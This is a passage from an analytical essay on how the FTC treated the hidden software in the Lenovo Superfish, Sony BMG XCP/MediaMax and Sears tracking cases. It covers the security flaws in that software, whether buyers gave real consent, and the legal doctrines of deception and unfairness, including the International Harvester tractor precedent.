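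The key was encrypted with a password. Graham wrote a program to guess it, but the program could try only a couple of hundred passwords a second, and a small dictionary of common passwords didn't contain the right one. He reasoned that VisualDiscovery needed the password to use the key, so the password was probably in the same memory file. He narrowed the file's text to words made up only of lower-case letters, which left 2,203 candidates. Ten seconds later the program found the password, "komodia", which is the name of the company that made the interception tool.

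A stronger password would have slowed Graham down without protecting the key for long, because the program had to carry both the password and the key. Using the same key on different laptops was the more serious mistake, because once Graham had it from one machine, he had it for every laptop with the original version of the program.

An attacker who ran a Wi-Fi hotspot could impersonate a bank by presenting a forged certificate signed with Superfish's key. A well-designed proxy would have refused a certificate from outside that bore its own signature, but Valsorda notes that Komodia's did not. Someone who merely recorded the Wi-Fi traffic could not have decrypted it with the key, which protected only the connection between the browser and the proxy. That connection never left the laptop, and beyond it the proxy used the bank's real certificate. Several of Graham's readers doubted for this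 reason that anyone was in danger, but their argument holds only for recorded traffic.

On 19 February, Graham wrote that he could "in theory" intercept the traffic of Lenovo owners in a café, and two days later he described doing it. Errata Security's *Exploiting the Superfish certificate* (2015) shows the equipment, a palm-sized computer costing about $35 with a Wi-Fi adapter attached. He said it took about three hours to get the key and password and another three to set up the hotspot. The FTC says that researchers cracked the password in less than an hour, but it may be referring to someone else, since Graham credits two people with finding the password before him.

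Attackers could also use the key to sign software. Rogers warned that they could make a virus look like a genuine Microsoft program, and the FTC alleged more generally that the flaw made it easier to trick owners into downloading malicious software.

### What VisualDiscovery sent to Superfish

VisualDiscovery could read everything that passed through it. The FTC lists login details, Social Security numbers, financial and medical information, and web-based email. The program sent Superfish much less than this:

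- the address of the web page the owner visited
- the text beside images on shopping sites
- the name of the shop
- the laptop's IP address, which identifies its internet connection
- a unique identifier that Superfish had assigned to the laptop

Superfish stored this information. The FTC did not allege that the company took anyone's passwords or bank details, but said that it could have used the program to collect more at any time. Laptop owners would have had to rely on Superfish not to do so, without knowing that it could.

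CISA's *Lenovo Superfish Adware Vulnerable to HTTPS Spoofing*, an alert that US-CERT issued on 20 February 2015, reports that an affected laptop sent a request containing an identifier to a Superfish web address whenever the owner turned it on or off. US-CERT suggested looking for these requests to detect the software on a network. People who already suspected something could see the XCP player's messages to Sony in the same way.

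In its first public response, which MSPoweruser's *Lenovo Releases Official Statement On Superfish Issue* reproduces in full, Lenovo said that the software "does not record user information", that nobody tracked users and that every session was independent. If the FTC's account is correct, the statement was wrong about recording, and a fixed identifier would have let Superfish connect one session with the next. Lenovo may have meant only that Superfish did not know customers' names or build advertising profiles of them.

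The program also slowed browsing. The FTC cites a test that Superfish ran on an affected laptop, in which VisualDiscovery slowed download speeds by almost 25 percent and upload speeds by about 125 percent. A speed cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so the upload figure may mean that uploads took 125 percent longer, which would be a drop in speed of a little over half. The FTC does not explain the figure, and a commissioner's statement quoted by WRAL TechWire repeats it.

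Many websites displayed incorrectly or did not load. One man could not log on to his employer's private network because it did not recognise the Superfish certificate. This gave him a visible fault to investigate, though he was unlikely to suspect a shopping program first.

### The disclosures of February 2015

A security researcher privately warned Lenovo about Superfish in September 2014, and customers complained about the program on Lenovo's support forums in the following months. In January 2015 a forum administrator, Mark Hopkins, wrote that Lenovo had "temporarily removed" Superfish from its consumer machines until a corrected version was ready. iTnews' *Lenovo caught pre-installing adware on laptops* also quotes him as saying that Lenovo had asked Superfish to send a fix automatically to laptops already sold. However, the FTC alleged that Lenovo did not update laptops that had the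 original version, so the request seems to have had no effect.

The wider public learned of the interception on the evening of 18 February, when Mike Shaver, an engineer at Facebook, described it on Twitter, according to Engadget's *How could Lenovo miss its Superfish security hole?* (2015). Rogers and Graham published their findings the next day. Lenovo said it had "thoroughly investigated this technology" and found no evidence to support the security concerns. Its chief technology officer, Peter Hortensius, called the problems theoretical, the same word First 4 Internet had used about XCP.

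The response also said that Superfish had switched off its servers in January, so the product was "no longer active". Shutting down the servers would have stopped the advertisements, but it did not affect the root certificate on each laptop or the private key, which were all an attacker needed.

Techdirt reported that Lenovo quietly changed its statement within hours. In the revised text, still dated 19 February, Lenovo (2015) apologised and left out the sentence about finding no evidence. By 20 February it had admitted the vulnerability and said it had not known of it "until yesterday". Its security advisory, *SuperFish Vulnerability* (Lenovo, 2015), rated the severity as high.

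Lenovo's claim of ignorance is hard to reconcile with the warning of September 2014, after which it began installing a version without the root certificate. The FTC says only that the researcher reported "problems" with how the program handled encrypted sites. Lenovo could have thought these were faults in loading pages and not understood that strangers could exploit them. Even so, its claim to have investigated thoroughly was untrue or the investigation was poor, since Graham found the key in about three hours.

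### Why uninstalling was not enough

Uninstalling VisualDiscovery through the Control Panel removed the proxy and its faulty check of websites' certificates, but left Superfish's root certificate in the root store. The browser then connected to websites directly, but would still accept any forged certificate signed with Superfish's key, which was already on the internet. Opting out through the program's pop-up stopped only the advertisements and left the interception running.

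Rogers tested Lenovo's first removal instructions. They removed the program but did not mention the certificate, which he considered the worst part. People who followed them could still be exposed, as with the early XCP uninstallers. Rogers told owners to open the Windows list of trusted root authorities, find the entry named "Superfish, Inc" and delete it. Firefox users had to do the same in Firefox.

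In an open letter of 23 February, Lenovo (2015) said that it had provided a manual fix for Superfish on the 19th and an automated removal tool on the 20th. It said Microsoft, McAfee and Symantec had also updated their security software on the 20th to remove the program. US-CERT recommended Lenovo's tool, which also deleted the certificates. The antivirus updates probably helped more people, because they reached owners who had never heard of Superfish.

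The second version of VisualDiscovery, from December 2014, had neither flaw because it did not operate on encrypted sites. Superfish could evidently supply a shopping program that did not decrypt users' banking traffic, although this version showed no advertisements on encrypted pages.

Some shops were still selling laptops with the original version in June 2015, four months after Graham published the password. Lenovo argued that unsold stock was safe because the antivirus program would scan a new laptop and remove Superfish soon after the owner first switched it on. This would work only if the owner had one of the updated antivirus programs and left it active.

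### Evidence of harm

When Lenovo settled in 2017, it said it was "not aware of any actual instances" of a third party using the flaws to read a customer's communications, SecurityWeek reported. Nobody has published a confirmed case since. This offers limited reassurance, because the victim of a successful attack would have seen a padlock and an apparently normal page. EFF described the same difficulty with PrivDog, another program that interfered with certificates. EFF had collected over 17,000 certificates from PrivDog users but could not tell whether any of them came from an attack.

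The FTC offered two pieces of evidence on whether attacks had occurred. Data from EFF's Observatory showed that some owners of affected laptops had visited sites with invalid certificates and received no warning. This confirms that the faulty check mattered in ordinary use, but invalid certificates often result from a site owner's carelessness rather than an attack. Some customers also complained of fraud on their bank accounts or credit cards within months of buying the laptops. These complaints prove little on their own, since among several hundred thousand people some would have suffered card fraud anyway.

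Superfish also harmed owners who were never attacked. They had paid for laptops whose browsers could no longer reliably warn them about impostor websites and loaded many pages slowly or not at all. According to the FTC, many also spent considerable time removing the program and its certificate.

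## What counts as consent to installed software

Sony BMG and Lenovo could each claim that customers had agreed to the software. Anyone who installed XCP had clicked to accept a licence, and Lenovo's customers had seen a pop-up with a link for opting out. Whether this was consent depends on what customers knew at the time and what would have happened if they had refused.

In the usual procedure, as Halderman and Felten describe it, an installer displays a licence agreement that tells the user, "in theory at least", what the software is for, and installs the software only if the user accepts. This kind of consent has three parts. The installer tells users what the software will do before they decide (notice). Users do something to show that they agree, such as clicking a button labelled "install" (assent). Users who say no end up without the software (effective refusal).

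A vendor can meet some conditions of consent and fail others. Princeton CITP's *CD Copy Protection* identifies two ways to get software onto a computer against the owner's wishes: misleading the owner about it and installing it without permission. XCP's makers asked buyers for permission but kept them ignorant about the software. MediaMax's makers also asked, but they installed part of the software beforehand and left it there if the buyer refused.

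### Licences that left out what mattered

Buyers could refuse XCP, but they weren't told enough about what they were accepting. In his second post, archived by Microsoft, Russinovich pointed out that the licence did not disclose the cloaking or the lack of an uninstaller. He argued that buyers who accepted it were also losing control of part of their computers.

Sony BMG's licence ran to 3,000 words by EFF's count, which was enough room to disclose that the software hid files. EFF highlighted terms that required buyers to delete their copies of the music if the CD was stolen in a burglary or if they filed for bankruptcy, and that capped Sony BMG's liability to them at five dollars. Another term let the company use what EFF called backdoors in the software to enforce its rights, at any time and without notice. That term did not specify the measures it allowed, so few people would guess that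 they included hiding files from them, though Sony BMG might have argued that they did.

In a Slashdot (2005) discussion, a reader posted what appears to be part of the licence. According to this text, the software would stay on the computer "until removed or deleted", and nobody would use it to collect personal information. If the copy is accurate, the licence misled buyers about how easily they could remove XCP. The promise about personal information is harder to judge, since the player sent Sony an album number and the computer's internet address but no name.

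The FTC alleged that the jewel cases of Sony BMG's CDs did not adequately disclose that buyers had to install software before playing the disc on a computer. Halderman and Felten found that many of the discs, though not all, carried some statement about protection software. It was generally in tiny print and confusingly worded, and it did not say plainly that inserting the disc would start or install a program.

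Lenovo's notice was worse, because even an owner who read everything would not have learned about the interception. According to the FTC, the pop-up linked to a licence agreement and a privacy policy for VisualDiscovery, and neither disclosed the interception. Owners had no other source for this information. Lenovo had worked with Superfish on the wording of the pop-up, so it could not blame the omission entirely on Superfish.

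### When closing a window counted as agreement

Lenovo's pop-up appeared once, the first time the owner visited a shopping site. It contained the words "your browser is enabled with VisualDiscovery" and a small, easy-to-miss opt-out link at the bottom. Closing the pop-up with the "x" or clicking anywhere else on the screen opted the owner in.

People usually close a pop-up because they don't want what it offers, so Lenovo was treating a common form of refusal as consent. A complete description of the interception would not have fixed this, because closing a window shows only that someone wants it gone. VisualDiscovery was also running before the pop-up appeared, so the owner could at best agree to it after the fact.

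The Sony BMG discs also raised the question of consent, because both XCP and MediaMax ran some software before the buyer had agreed to anything. Some people in the record industry argued that the need to block copying justified this. Halderman and Felten thought that most people don't expect a music CD to load software, so inserting one is hardly consent to running it. But a disc has to run some software to display a licence. Princeton CITP's *Sony CDs and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* tentatively concludes that, under the main US law against unauthorised access to computers, XCP was in a grey area but "probably okay", while MediaMax "may well be in violation".

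Before the buyer accepted or declined the license agreement, XCP's installer did little beyond monitoring for CD-copying software, while MediaMax did much more.

### Saying no to MediaMax

Princeton CITP's *MediaMax Permanently Installs and Runs Unwanted Software, Even If User Declines EULA* (2005) reports that a MediaMax disc put over 12 megabytes of software on the computer before the licence appeared. The software included a driver that interfered with copying, and the installer started it at once. If the user declined the licence, the driver kept running until the computer shut down, and its file stayed on the computer. Halderman and Felten found that both versions of MediaMax left the driver behind, but the FTC's complaint mentions leftover files only for version 5.0.

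The installer normally set the driver not to start again after a restart. Then a reader of the Princeton blog noticed that playing the same disc more than once could change this setting. Halderman had missed the problem because he had begun each of his tests with a fresh copy of Windows, which no ordinary customer does. When he tested again, he found three sequences that could make the driver start with the computer every time, even if the user declined the licence on each occasion:

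- playing a version 3 disc and later a version 5 disc
- playing a version 5 disc and later a version 3 disc
- playing a version 5 disc, restarting the computer, and later playing the same disc or another version 5 disc

Weeks or months could pass between the steps. Halderman thought the circumstances were so common that permanent activation was "practically inevitable" for people who played these CDs on their computers.

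Halderman and Felten could not tell whether SunnComm intended the driver to become permanently active after a user refused it. The activation seemed to come from a part of the installer meant to upgrade older copies of the driver, and SunnComm may never have tested what happened after a refusal. One commenter on the blog suggested that the programmers may have decided to reactivate any driver that was switched off, without considering that the user might have clicked "No". That is plausible, but it explains only the permanent activation. Halderman and Felten thought SunnComm had deliberately chosen to install the driver before asking and to leave it there after a refusal.

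Better notice would not have helped these users, who had already said no.

Lenovo's opt-out stopped the advertisements but not the interception. This failure was harder to notice because most owners only ever saw the advertisements, so once those disappeared, the opt-out would have seemed to work.

### The standard in the Sony BMG order

The FTC's 2007 order against Sony BMG requires "clear and prominent" disclosure to obtain consent. Under the order's definition, text on a package must contrast with the background and be large enough, and in a noticeable enough place, for an ordinary consumer to read and understand it. On a screen, the disclosure must be unavoidable, appear before any copy-protection software installs, stay up long enough to read, and use understandable language. Sony BMG also may not contradict or soften the disclosure anywhere else on the screen, on the package or in advertising.

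Parts I to III and Part V of the order apply this definition:

| Part | What Sony BMG must disclose | Where | What the buyer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | That software will install, how many copies it allows, and which file formats it allows for portable players | Package | Nothing |
| II | The same information | Screen, before installation | Click a button clearly labelled as starting the installation |
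| III | That buyers who decline cannot play the music on a computer | Package and screen | Click a button of the same kind |
| V | That the player sends information over the internet, and that buyers who decline cannot play the music on a computer | Screen for the sending, package for the effect of declining | Click a button clearly labelled as agreeing to the sending |

Part V of the order requires separate disclosure and assent for copy protection and for letting the player contact Sony, so agreeing to the first does not cover the second. MediaMax's early installation would clearly violate Part II. Lenovo's pop-up appeared after installation and had no button for accepting, so it would also have violated Part II if the order had covered Lenovo.

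The order also bans cloaking, even by companies that disclose it. Such a ban protects the owner's ability to withdraw consent, because someone who agrees to a program today may want to remove it next year and cannot do so if it is hidden from them.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, wanted the FTC to require a disclosure separate from the licence, as the agency had in two recent adware settlements. The FTC (2007) declined. It reasoned that the first screen of a licence, which appears automatically, is the only part users cannot avoid, so a disclosure inside the licence would satisfy the order only if it appeared on that screen. The FTC would not say that disclosure in a licence alone is always insufficient, and said it would judge such cases individually by asking what information matters to consumers and what overall impression they get.

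### Sears and the accurate licence

One such case came two years later, over software that the retailer Sears offered visitors to its websites between April 2007 and January 2008. According to the FTC's complaint, 15% of visitors saw an invitation to join an online community called My SHC Community. Those who gave an email address received a message offering $10 to members who installed "research software" and kept it for at least a month. The message said the software would "confidentially track your online browsing".

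People who went ahead reached a registration page that showed the licence in a small box, ten lines at a time. An accurate description of what the software did began at about line 75. The software monitored all internet activity on the computer, including secure sessions in which people checked their bank accounts or filled in forms. It sent Sears's servers data including the text of bank statements, drug prescription records, library borrowing histories, and the senders and subjects of some emails.

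Sears did much more than Lenovo to obtain users' assent. Users had to tick an empty box to confirm that they had read and agreed to the terms, then approve the installation on a separate page. The program appeared under its own name in the list of installed software, and the licence explained how to remove it. The FTC acknowledged that the software worked substantially as the licence described. It still charged Sears with deception, because the invitation mentioned only "online browsing" and the full extent of the tracking was disclosed deep in the licence.

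The Sears licence ran to 2,971 words, about the same as Sony BMG's, according to a count by Ben Edelman of Harvard quoted in eWeek's *Sears Christmas Spyware Surprise*. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA comments to FTC regarding Sears petition* (2017) calls it a 54-page statement, which makes it sound longer than it was, because each page was a screen of ten lines. A determined person could have read it in a quarter of an hour. Edelman argued that few people would reach the tenth screen, where the monitoring of all internet activity appeared.

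In November 2005, Russinovich asked his readers whether XCP would have become a major story if its licence had disclosed the hiding and the contact with Sony "somewhere deep within it". He feared that such conduct would be just as unethical but legal in most states. The Sears case suggests that burying the disclosure would not have protected Sony BMG from the FTC. However, Sears settled, so no court tested the charge, which depended on a misleading description outside the licence. A company that said nothing outside its licence would raise the separate legal question of when silence is deceptive.

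The FTC's order required Sears to describe the tracking on a separate screen before showing any licence, and to obtain consent through a button that was not preselected. The FTC had declined to impose this requirement on Sony BMG.

### Notices that buyers cannot understand

Few Lenovo owners would have known what they were being asked even if the pop-up had said, accurately and in large type, that VisualDiscovery operated as a local proxy and installed a self-signed root certificate. A commenter on the Princeton blog who had used computers for many years wrote that he did not know what a kernel was and had never heard of autorun, and he suspected that most people were like him.

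Both FTC orders require understandable language. Sears, for example, had to tell people whether the software would collect information from secure sessions, whether this could include financial or health details, how the data might be used, and whether anyone else might use it. People can weigh these consequences without understanding how the software works. For VisualDiscovery, it would have been adequate to tell users that the program could read everything they sent to their bank.

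eWeek's *When Vendors Install Malware* accepts that no vendor can reasonably describe every aspect of a complicated program, but it treats leaving out a rootkit as deceitful, not concise. The FTC made a similar argument about excessive detail when the Center for Democracy & Technology asked for a broader disclosure of file formats on Sony BMG's packages. It replied that adding details consumers don't care about would weaken the effect of the details they do care about.

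The FTC later relaxed the Sears order for this reason. In October 2017 Sears asked to exclude ordinary features of its mobile apps, such as remembering the contents of a customer's shopping cart. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Modifying Order* granted the request over the objections of several consumer groups. It called prominent notice of data collection that people already expect "burdensome and counterproductive", partly because a special request for consent could make them think something unusual was going on. Sears still had to give prominent notice of broad, unexpected tracking. The need for notice therefore depends on how far the software departs from what people expect, and hardly anyone expects a music CD to hide files or a shopping program to decrypt email.

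### Accepting the software or losing the music

Someone who declined XCP's licence could not play the disc on that computer, despite having already paid for the music.

The Sony BMG order allows the company to require buyers to install its software before they can play a disc on a computer, as long as it discloses this condition on the package as well as on the screen. A shopper who reads the package can decline to buy the disc and lose nothing, while a buyer who refuses the software at the computer loses part of what they paid for. Disclosure before the sale doesn't remove all the pressure, since a fan who wants a particular album may have no unprotected version to buy. But the disc would still play on a stereo, and people accept many products with conditions they dislike. Lenovo's customers could uninstall VisualDiscovery and keep the laptop. They would have been under more pressure if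 using the laptop had depended on keeping the program.

The licence terms on updates are more troubling. As EFF read the licence, it ended immediately if a buyer failed to install even one update, and the buyer then lost the music on the computer. Clicking "accept" in 2005 could show agreement to the software on the disc, if the notice was adequate, but not informed agreement to a 2006 update that First 4 Internet had not yet written.

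### If nobody reads the notice

Most people click through licences without reading them, and even Russinovich overlooked the copy-protection notice on Amazon's page. One might argue that Sony BMG's failure to disclose the cloaking therefore made no difference, since most buyers would never have read about it.

This objection is strong against long licences but weaker against the kind of notice the FTC required. A short statement on an unavoidable screen, next to the button that starts the installation, is far easier to read than 3,000 words in a box. Some people would still ignore it, but they would have had a fair chance to read it.

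People other than the buyers also read notices. EFF's lawyers read the Sony BMG licence and published a list of its terms on 9 November 2005, nine days after Russinovich's first post. A blog post, *The World According to the Sony BMG* (2005), soon passed the list on to people who would never have opened the licence. Edelman did the same for Sears, finding the tracking in the company's own text. MediaPost notes that he had also identified comScore as the firm behind the software the year before the FTC announced its case. Russinovich, by contrast, had to use a rootkit detector and disassemble a driver to find XCP's cloaking.

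A written notice also gives experts a claim to test. If a company says its player collects nothing, anyone can check by recording the player's network traffic. Regulators can use notices this way too. The Sony BMG order requires the company to keep every version of its disclosures, along with any tests or complaints that cast doubt on them, and to let the FTC inspect these records.

Expert scrutiny cannot replace the buyer's own consent, though. Edelman could read Sears's licence and warn others, but people who had already installed the software had agreed to terms they did not know about, and the FTC charged Sears on their behalf.

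## When hidden software is deceptive and when it is unfair

Sears sent people a misleading invitation, which gave the FTC a statement to object to. Sony BMG and Lenovo said very little about their software, so the FTC had to explain why these omissions broke the law. It relied on principles it had developed in a case about farm tractors.

The FTC's *International Harvester Co* (1984) concerned gasoline tractors whose fuel tanks sat just above and behind the engine. In ordinary use the fuel could get hot enough to boil. If the driver then loosened the fuel cap, gasoline could shoot out and catch fire. In one of the company's tests, it reached a height of twenty feet. These accidents killed at least one person and burned eleven others. International Harvester knew about the danger for seventeen years before it warned its customers directly, in 1980.

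An administrative law judge, who hears such cases first, found the company's silence both deceptive and unfair. On review, the commissioners upheld only the finding of unfairness. Their explanation of the difference between deception and unfairness still guides the agency. Ohlhausen (2017), in *Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen*, called it the FTC's most comprehensive effort to define deceptive omissions.

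### When silence is deceptive

The FTC set out the elements of deception in a policy statement in 1983, and the commissioners applied them to the tractors. The agency must show that:

- a claim, practice or omission is likely to mislead consumers
- those consumers are interpreting it reasonably
- the misleading effect is material, meaning that it is likely to influence what people buy or how they use it

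To prove deception, the FTC does not have to show that anyone was injured or that the seller meant to mislead. It also presumes that some claims are material, including every express claim and any implied claim about a product's safety, cost or fitness for its purpose. The commissioners defended these shortcuts by arguing that deception never has benefits to weigh against the harm.

Because deception is relatively easy to prove, the FTC limits which omissions count as deceptive. One kind that counts is the half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what the seller leaves out. For example, the FTC challenged advertisements that promised Geritol, a vitamin and iron product, would relieve tiredness but did not mention that most tiredness has causes other than a lack of vitamins or iron.

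A seller can also deceive without making any statement, if the circumstances of the sale imply something false. Someone who sells a used product that looks new, or an abridged book that looks complete, deceives the buyer by keeping quiet. The commissioners concluded from such cases that anyone who offers a product for sale implies that it is reasonably fit for its intended use and free of gross safety hazards.

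In a pure omission, the seller says nothing about a subject and nothing in the circumstances gives the silence a meaning. The FTC does not treat this as deceptive, even if buyers have a false belief the seller could have corrected, because buyers can be mistaken about almost anything. The commissioners imagined customers who wanted to know the sodium content of canned beans or the canner's policy on trade with Chile. A seller who had to satisfy all of them would fill every advertisement with disclaimers. The commissioners added that pure omissions are not generally deliberate, so the FTC cannot presume that requiring disclosure would do more good than harm.

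The deception claim against International Harvester depended on whether the company, by selling its tractors, had falsely implied that they were fit for use. It had made about 1.3 million gasoline tractors since 1939, and the commissioners knew of twelve that had injured someone in this way, or fewer than one in 100,000. They decided that a tractor with so small a risk was still reasonably fit for use, so the company had implied nothing false.

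### The seven charges

The FTC's complaint *In the Matter of SONY BMG Music Entertainment* contains four charges. Ten years later, the FTC brought three charges against Lenovo. The names in this table are for convenience and do not come from the complaints.

| Company | Charge | Type | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony BMG | Copying | Deceptive | It did not adequately disclose that XCP and MediaMax discs install software, allow only three copies and restrict transfers to portable players |
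| Sony BMG | Player | Deceptive | It did not adequately disclose that the player sends an internet address and album number to a server and uses them to show images and promotions |
| Sony BMG | Installation | Unfair | It installed XCP and MediaMax 5.0, which exposed computers to security risks, without adequate notice and consent |
| Sony BMG | Removal | Unfair | It installed XCP and both versions of MediaMax, which owners could not find or remove with reasonable effort |
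| Lenovo | Disclosure | Deceptive | Its pop-up described a shopping aid and did not mention the interception or the collection of browsing data |
| Lenovo | Interception | Unfair | It preinstalled software that intercepted web traffic and sent browsing data to Superfish, without adequate notice or informed consent |
| Lenovo | Review | Unfair | It did not take reasonable steps to assess and address security risks in other companies' software |

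In the Sony BMG case, the FTC treated the rootkit's cloaking as unfair because it created a security risk and kept owners from removing the software. Neither deception charge involved the rootkit, even though it made the case famous.

The copying charge depends on something close to implied fitness. The FTC said that by selling music CDs, Sony BMG implied that buyers could use them on a computer in the usual ways, including copying the music for themselves and moving it to a portable player. The discs allowed direct transfers only to players that used secure Windows formats or, in some cases, Sony's own ATRAC format, so buyers couldn't transfer the music directly to an Apple iPod. A buyer in 2005 could reasonably expect to put a new album on an iPod, and many would have chosen differently if they had known they couldn't.

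The disclosure charge against Lenovo concerns a half-truth. The pop-up told owners that VisualDiscovery would help them find similar products and the best prices "while you shop". This was true, but it suggested that the program did nothing on a bank's website, where it actually decrypted the owner's password.

The FTC based the deception charge on the half-truth in Lenovo's pop-up, not on Lenovo's silence before the sale. Without the pop-up there would have been no half-truth, but Lenovo could still have faced both the deception and interception charges. Ohlhausen notes that the FTC could also have based the deception charge on what the sale itself implied, and the interception charge did not depend on any statement by Lenovo.

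### The disagreement over slow browsing

In September 2017 the FTC's only two commissioners, Ohlhausen and Terrell McSweeny, approved the Lenovo complaint and settlement 2–0 (FTC, 2017). But they disagreed in separate statements about how much of Lenovo's silence was deceptive (Federal Register, 2017).

Besides the interception and data collection, McSweeny wanted the disclosure charge to cover Lenovo's failure to tell owners that VisualDiscovery would put pop-up ads on shopping sites and slow their browsing. She relied on a principle from the tractor decision, that silence can imply that a product meets the "irreducible minimum performance standards of a particular class of good". In her view, Lenovo had deceptively omitted that the program would "alter the very internet experience for which most consumers buy a computer". She also believed that most owners would have kept VisualDiscovery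 inactive if they had fully understood it.

Ohlhausen thought only the interception was deceptive, and she explained why with two examples about cars. A dealer who sells a normal-looking car with a top speed of 35 miles per hour must disclose this to the buyer, because people expect a car to reach highway speeds. But a dealer does not have to mention that some drivers might find the seatbelt warning annoyingly loud, because buyers have no ordinary expectations about seatbelt warnings, so saying nothing does not mislead them. The slow car example comes from a footnote in the tractor decision.

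Ohlhausen considered the interception comparable to the slow car because it disabled a critical security feature of the browser, a gross hazard that made VisualDiscovery unfit for use as software. She considered the ads and the slower browsing mere irritations, like the seatbelt warning. Lenovo had disclosed the ads, though not as well as it could have. She also argued that people expect advertising software to be intrusive, if they expect anything from it, as the popularity of ad blockers shows.

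The two commissioners were partly talking about different products. Ohlhausen compared VisualDiscovery with other advertising software, while McSweeny compared it with what people expect from a computer. McSweeny's comparison seems better, because Lenovo's customers had bought a laptop and had not asked for advertising software.

But this doesn't settle the matter in her favour. A laptop that downloads files a quarter more slowly can still browse the web, much as a car with a top speed of 80 miles per hour instead of 105 can still use the highway. A laptop that couldn't load many websites at all would be closer to the 35-mile-an-hour car. The FTC also alleged that many websites would not load, but the only measurements it cited came from Superfish's own test of one laptop, so it is hard to say how badly the program affected a typical owner.

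WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, suggests looking at what is common in the industry. New computers and phones often come with marketing software that affects their performance, so a reasonable buyer should expect some of it, but would not expect it to prevent secure use of encrypted websites. This approach supports Ohlhausen's conclusion without treating VisualDiscovery as the thing customers had bought. Its weakness is that manufacturers decide what is common. If enough of them install intrusive software, none of them has to mention it, and WSGR Data Advisor concedes that a buyer may struggle to find a machine without any.

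The FTC had taken a broader view of deception in 2007. In the player charge, it said Sony BMG had implied that buyers could listen to the discs on their computers. The messages the player sent did not prevent this, so on Ohlhausen's approach, failing to mention them looks like a pure omission. The charge makes more sense if buyers also expect to play a CD without the record company finding out. That expectation is reasonable, but it is hardly a minimum standard of performance, and Sony BMG settled before anyone could argue the point.

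Ohlhausen's wider concern was that if the FTC could call any unwelcome surprise deceptive, it would rarely have to meet the stricter test for unfairness, which Congress had written into the law. But McSweeny warned that the agency should not "turn a blind eye" to deceptive disclosures and opt-ins, particularly when they affect privacy and security.

### Software that is hidden but harmless

Suppose a laptop maker installs a program that counts how often the owner opens the lid, so that repair staff can judge the wear on the hinge. The program hides itself from the owner, and the maker never mentions it. The program sends nothing over the internet, does not slow the machine and gives attackers no way in.

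Under Ohlhausen's approach, not disclosing the counter is a pure omission, because the maker has said nothing that disclosure would correct and the laptop is fit for use. McSweeny's argument does not cover it either, because the counter leaves the owner's use of the internet unchanged. Some owners would probably refuse a hidden counter if the maker asked them, just as McSweeny thought most would refuse VisualDiscovery. That would make the information material, but to find deception the FTC would also need to show that the maker had said or implied something false. The counter is also not unfair, because it injures nobody.

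One could reply that the maker has misled the owner, because a cloaked program makes the computer display a false list of what is on it. The FTC's definition of deception covers misleading practices as well as statements. In the tractor decision, the commissioners also applied it to choices people make after a purchase, such as how to maintain a product. Deciding which programs to remove is such a choice, and the false list affects it. The argument would be stronger against XCP than against the lid counter, since far more people would want to remove XCP. The FTC didn't use this argument against Sony BMG, so nobody knows whether it would succeed.

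MediaMax 3.0 is the closest real example. Buyers had no adequate notice on the package that it would install itself, but the FTC left it out of the installation charge, which covers only software that exposed computers to security risks. The FTC included it in the removal charge because owners had trouble finding and removing it, although the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* mentions only XCP and MediaMax 5.0 for that charge. The agency evidently considered poor notice unfair only when it came with some injury.

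### The injury

A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. These requirements, which the commissioners applied to the tractors, are now part of the FTC Act.

The injury in the installation charge against Sony BMG was exposure to attack. Malicious programs could use XCP's cloaking to hide. MediaMax 5.0 had a privilege escalation vulnerability, which allowed someone sitting at the computer with a limited account, such as a guest's or a child's, to take full control of Windows. MediaMax installed the files responsible before the buyer had accepted or declined the licence.

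The FTC could point to harm that had already happened to support the removal charge. Owners had incurred substantial costs finding and removing the software, and those who deleted XCP by hand had lost the use of their CD drives.

In the interception charge against Lenovo, the FTC described the injury as interference with the owner's use of the internet, citing the slow and broken websites and the man who could not reach his employer's network. Slow browsing therefore counted against Lenovo as an injury rather than as something it had deceptively concealed. This helps explain how Ohlhausen could support the complaint as it stood and say that the outcome did not depend on her disagreement with McSweeny.

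The review charge concerned the security flaws, and there was little evidence that they had caused actual harm. EFF's data showed that some owners had missed warnings about invalid certificates, but nobody had confirmed an attack. Ohlhausen still called the interception a gross hazard, whereas the commissioners in 1984 had not considered the tractors unfit even though twelve drivers had been burned or killed.

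The two conclusions are easier to reconcile than they look. The commissioners could treat the accident rate as the best measure of the tractors' risk because it reflected more than forty years of experience with over a million tractors. They said the FTC would rely on the best indirect evidence it could find where such experience was lacking. It was lacking for VisualDiscovery, which had been on sale for about six months when researchers published its flaws, and the victim of a successful attack might never have noticed. Only a tiny fraction of the tractors ever hurt anyone, whereas every laptop with the original version of VisualDiscovery had lost a security check that its browser was supposed to perform.

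The tractor case also shows that a practice can be unfair even if it harms few people. The commissioners accepted that few people had suffered burns, but the injuries were severe enough to count as substantial.

### Whether buyers could have avoided it

International Harvester argued that drivers could have stayed safe by leaving the fuel cap alone. That was true, and for years its manuals had warned against removing the cap from a hot or running tractor. But most of the older manuals lacked the warning, and none explained that fuel might shoot out. The administrative law judge answered that drivers can avoid a danger only if they have the basic information they need.

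Sony BMG's customers were in a similar position. A buyer could have kept XCP off a computer by holding down the Shift key or playing the disc only on a stereo, but the FTC said that consumers could not reasonably prevent the injury because they did not know that the software existed or what harm it could do. Some buyers of MediaMax 5.0 discs tried to avoid the software by declining the licence, but the files with the security flaw stayed on their computers.

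Owners of Lenovo laptops could uninstall VisualDiscovery, but they had no reason to suspect that it was reading their email, and using the opt-out link did not stop the interception. The FTC added that owners had no way to discover that Lenovo had failed to check the software's security.

Concealment matters most at this point in the test. Hiding a program can prevent buyers from avoiding a harm they would otherwise have avoided easily, though it is not unfair in itself, as the lid counter shows. Publicity weakens the FTC's case over time. From late February 2015, a Lenovo owner who followed the news could find and use the removal tool. This would not help Lenovo much, because its customers had already been using the laptops for months and the removal itself took time.

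### Benefits, and what the FTC left alone

The FTC said least about benefits. In both complaints it simply asserted that none outweighed the harm.

The FTC's commissioners explained in 1984 that when a company has failed to warn people, the agency has to compare the risk of injury with the cost of a warning and of finding out what customers mistakenly believe. International Harvester's eventual safety programme, which included a letter to some 630,000 customers and the offer of a free replacement fuel cap, cost about $2.8 million, or less than $4.50 per customer. Sony BMG and Lenovo could have warned buyers far more cheaply, with a few sentences on a package or a screen.

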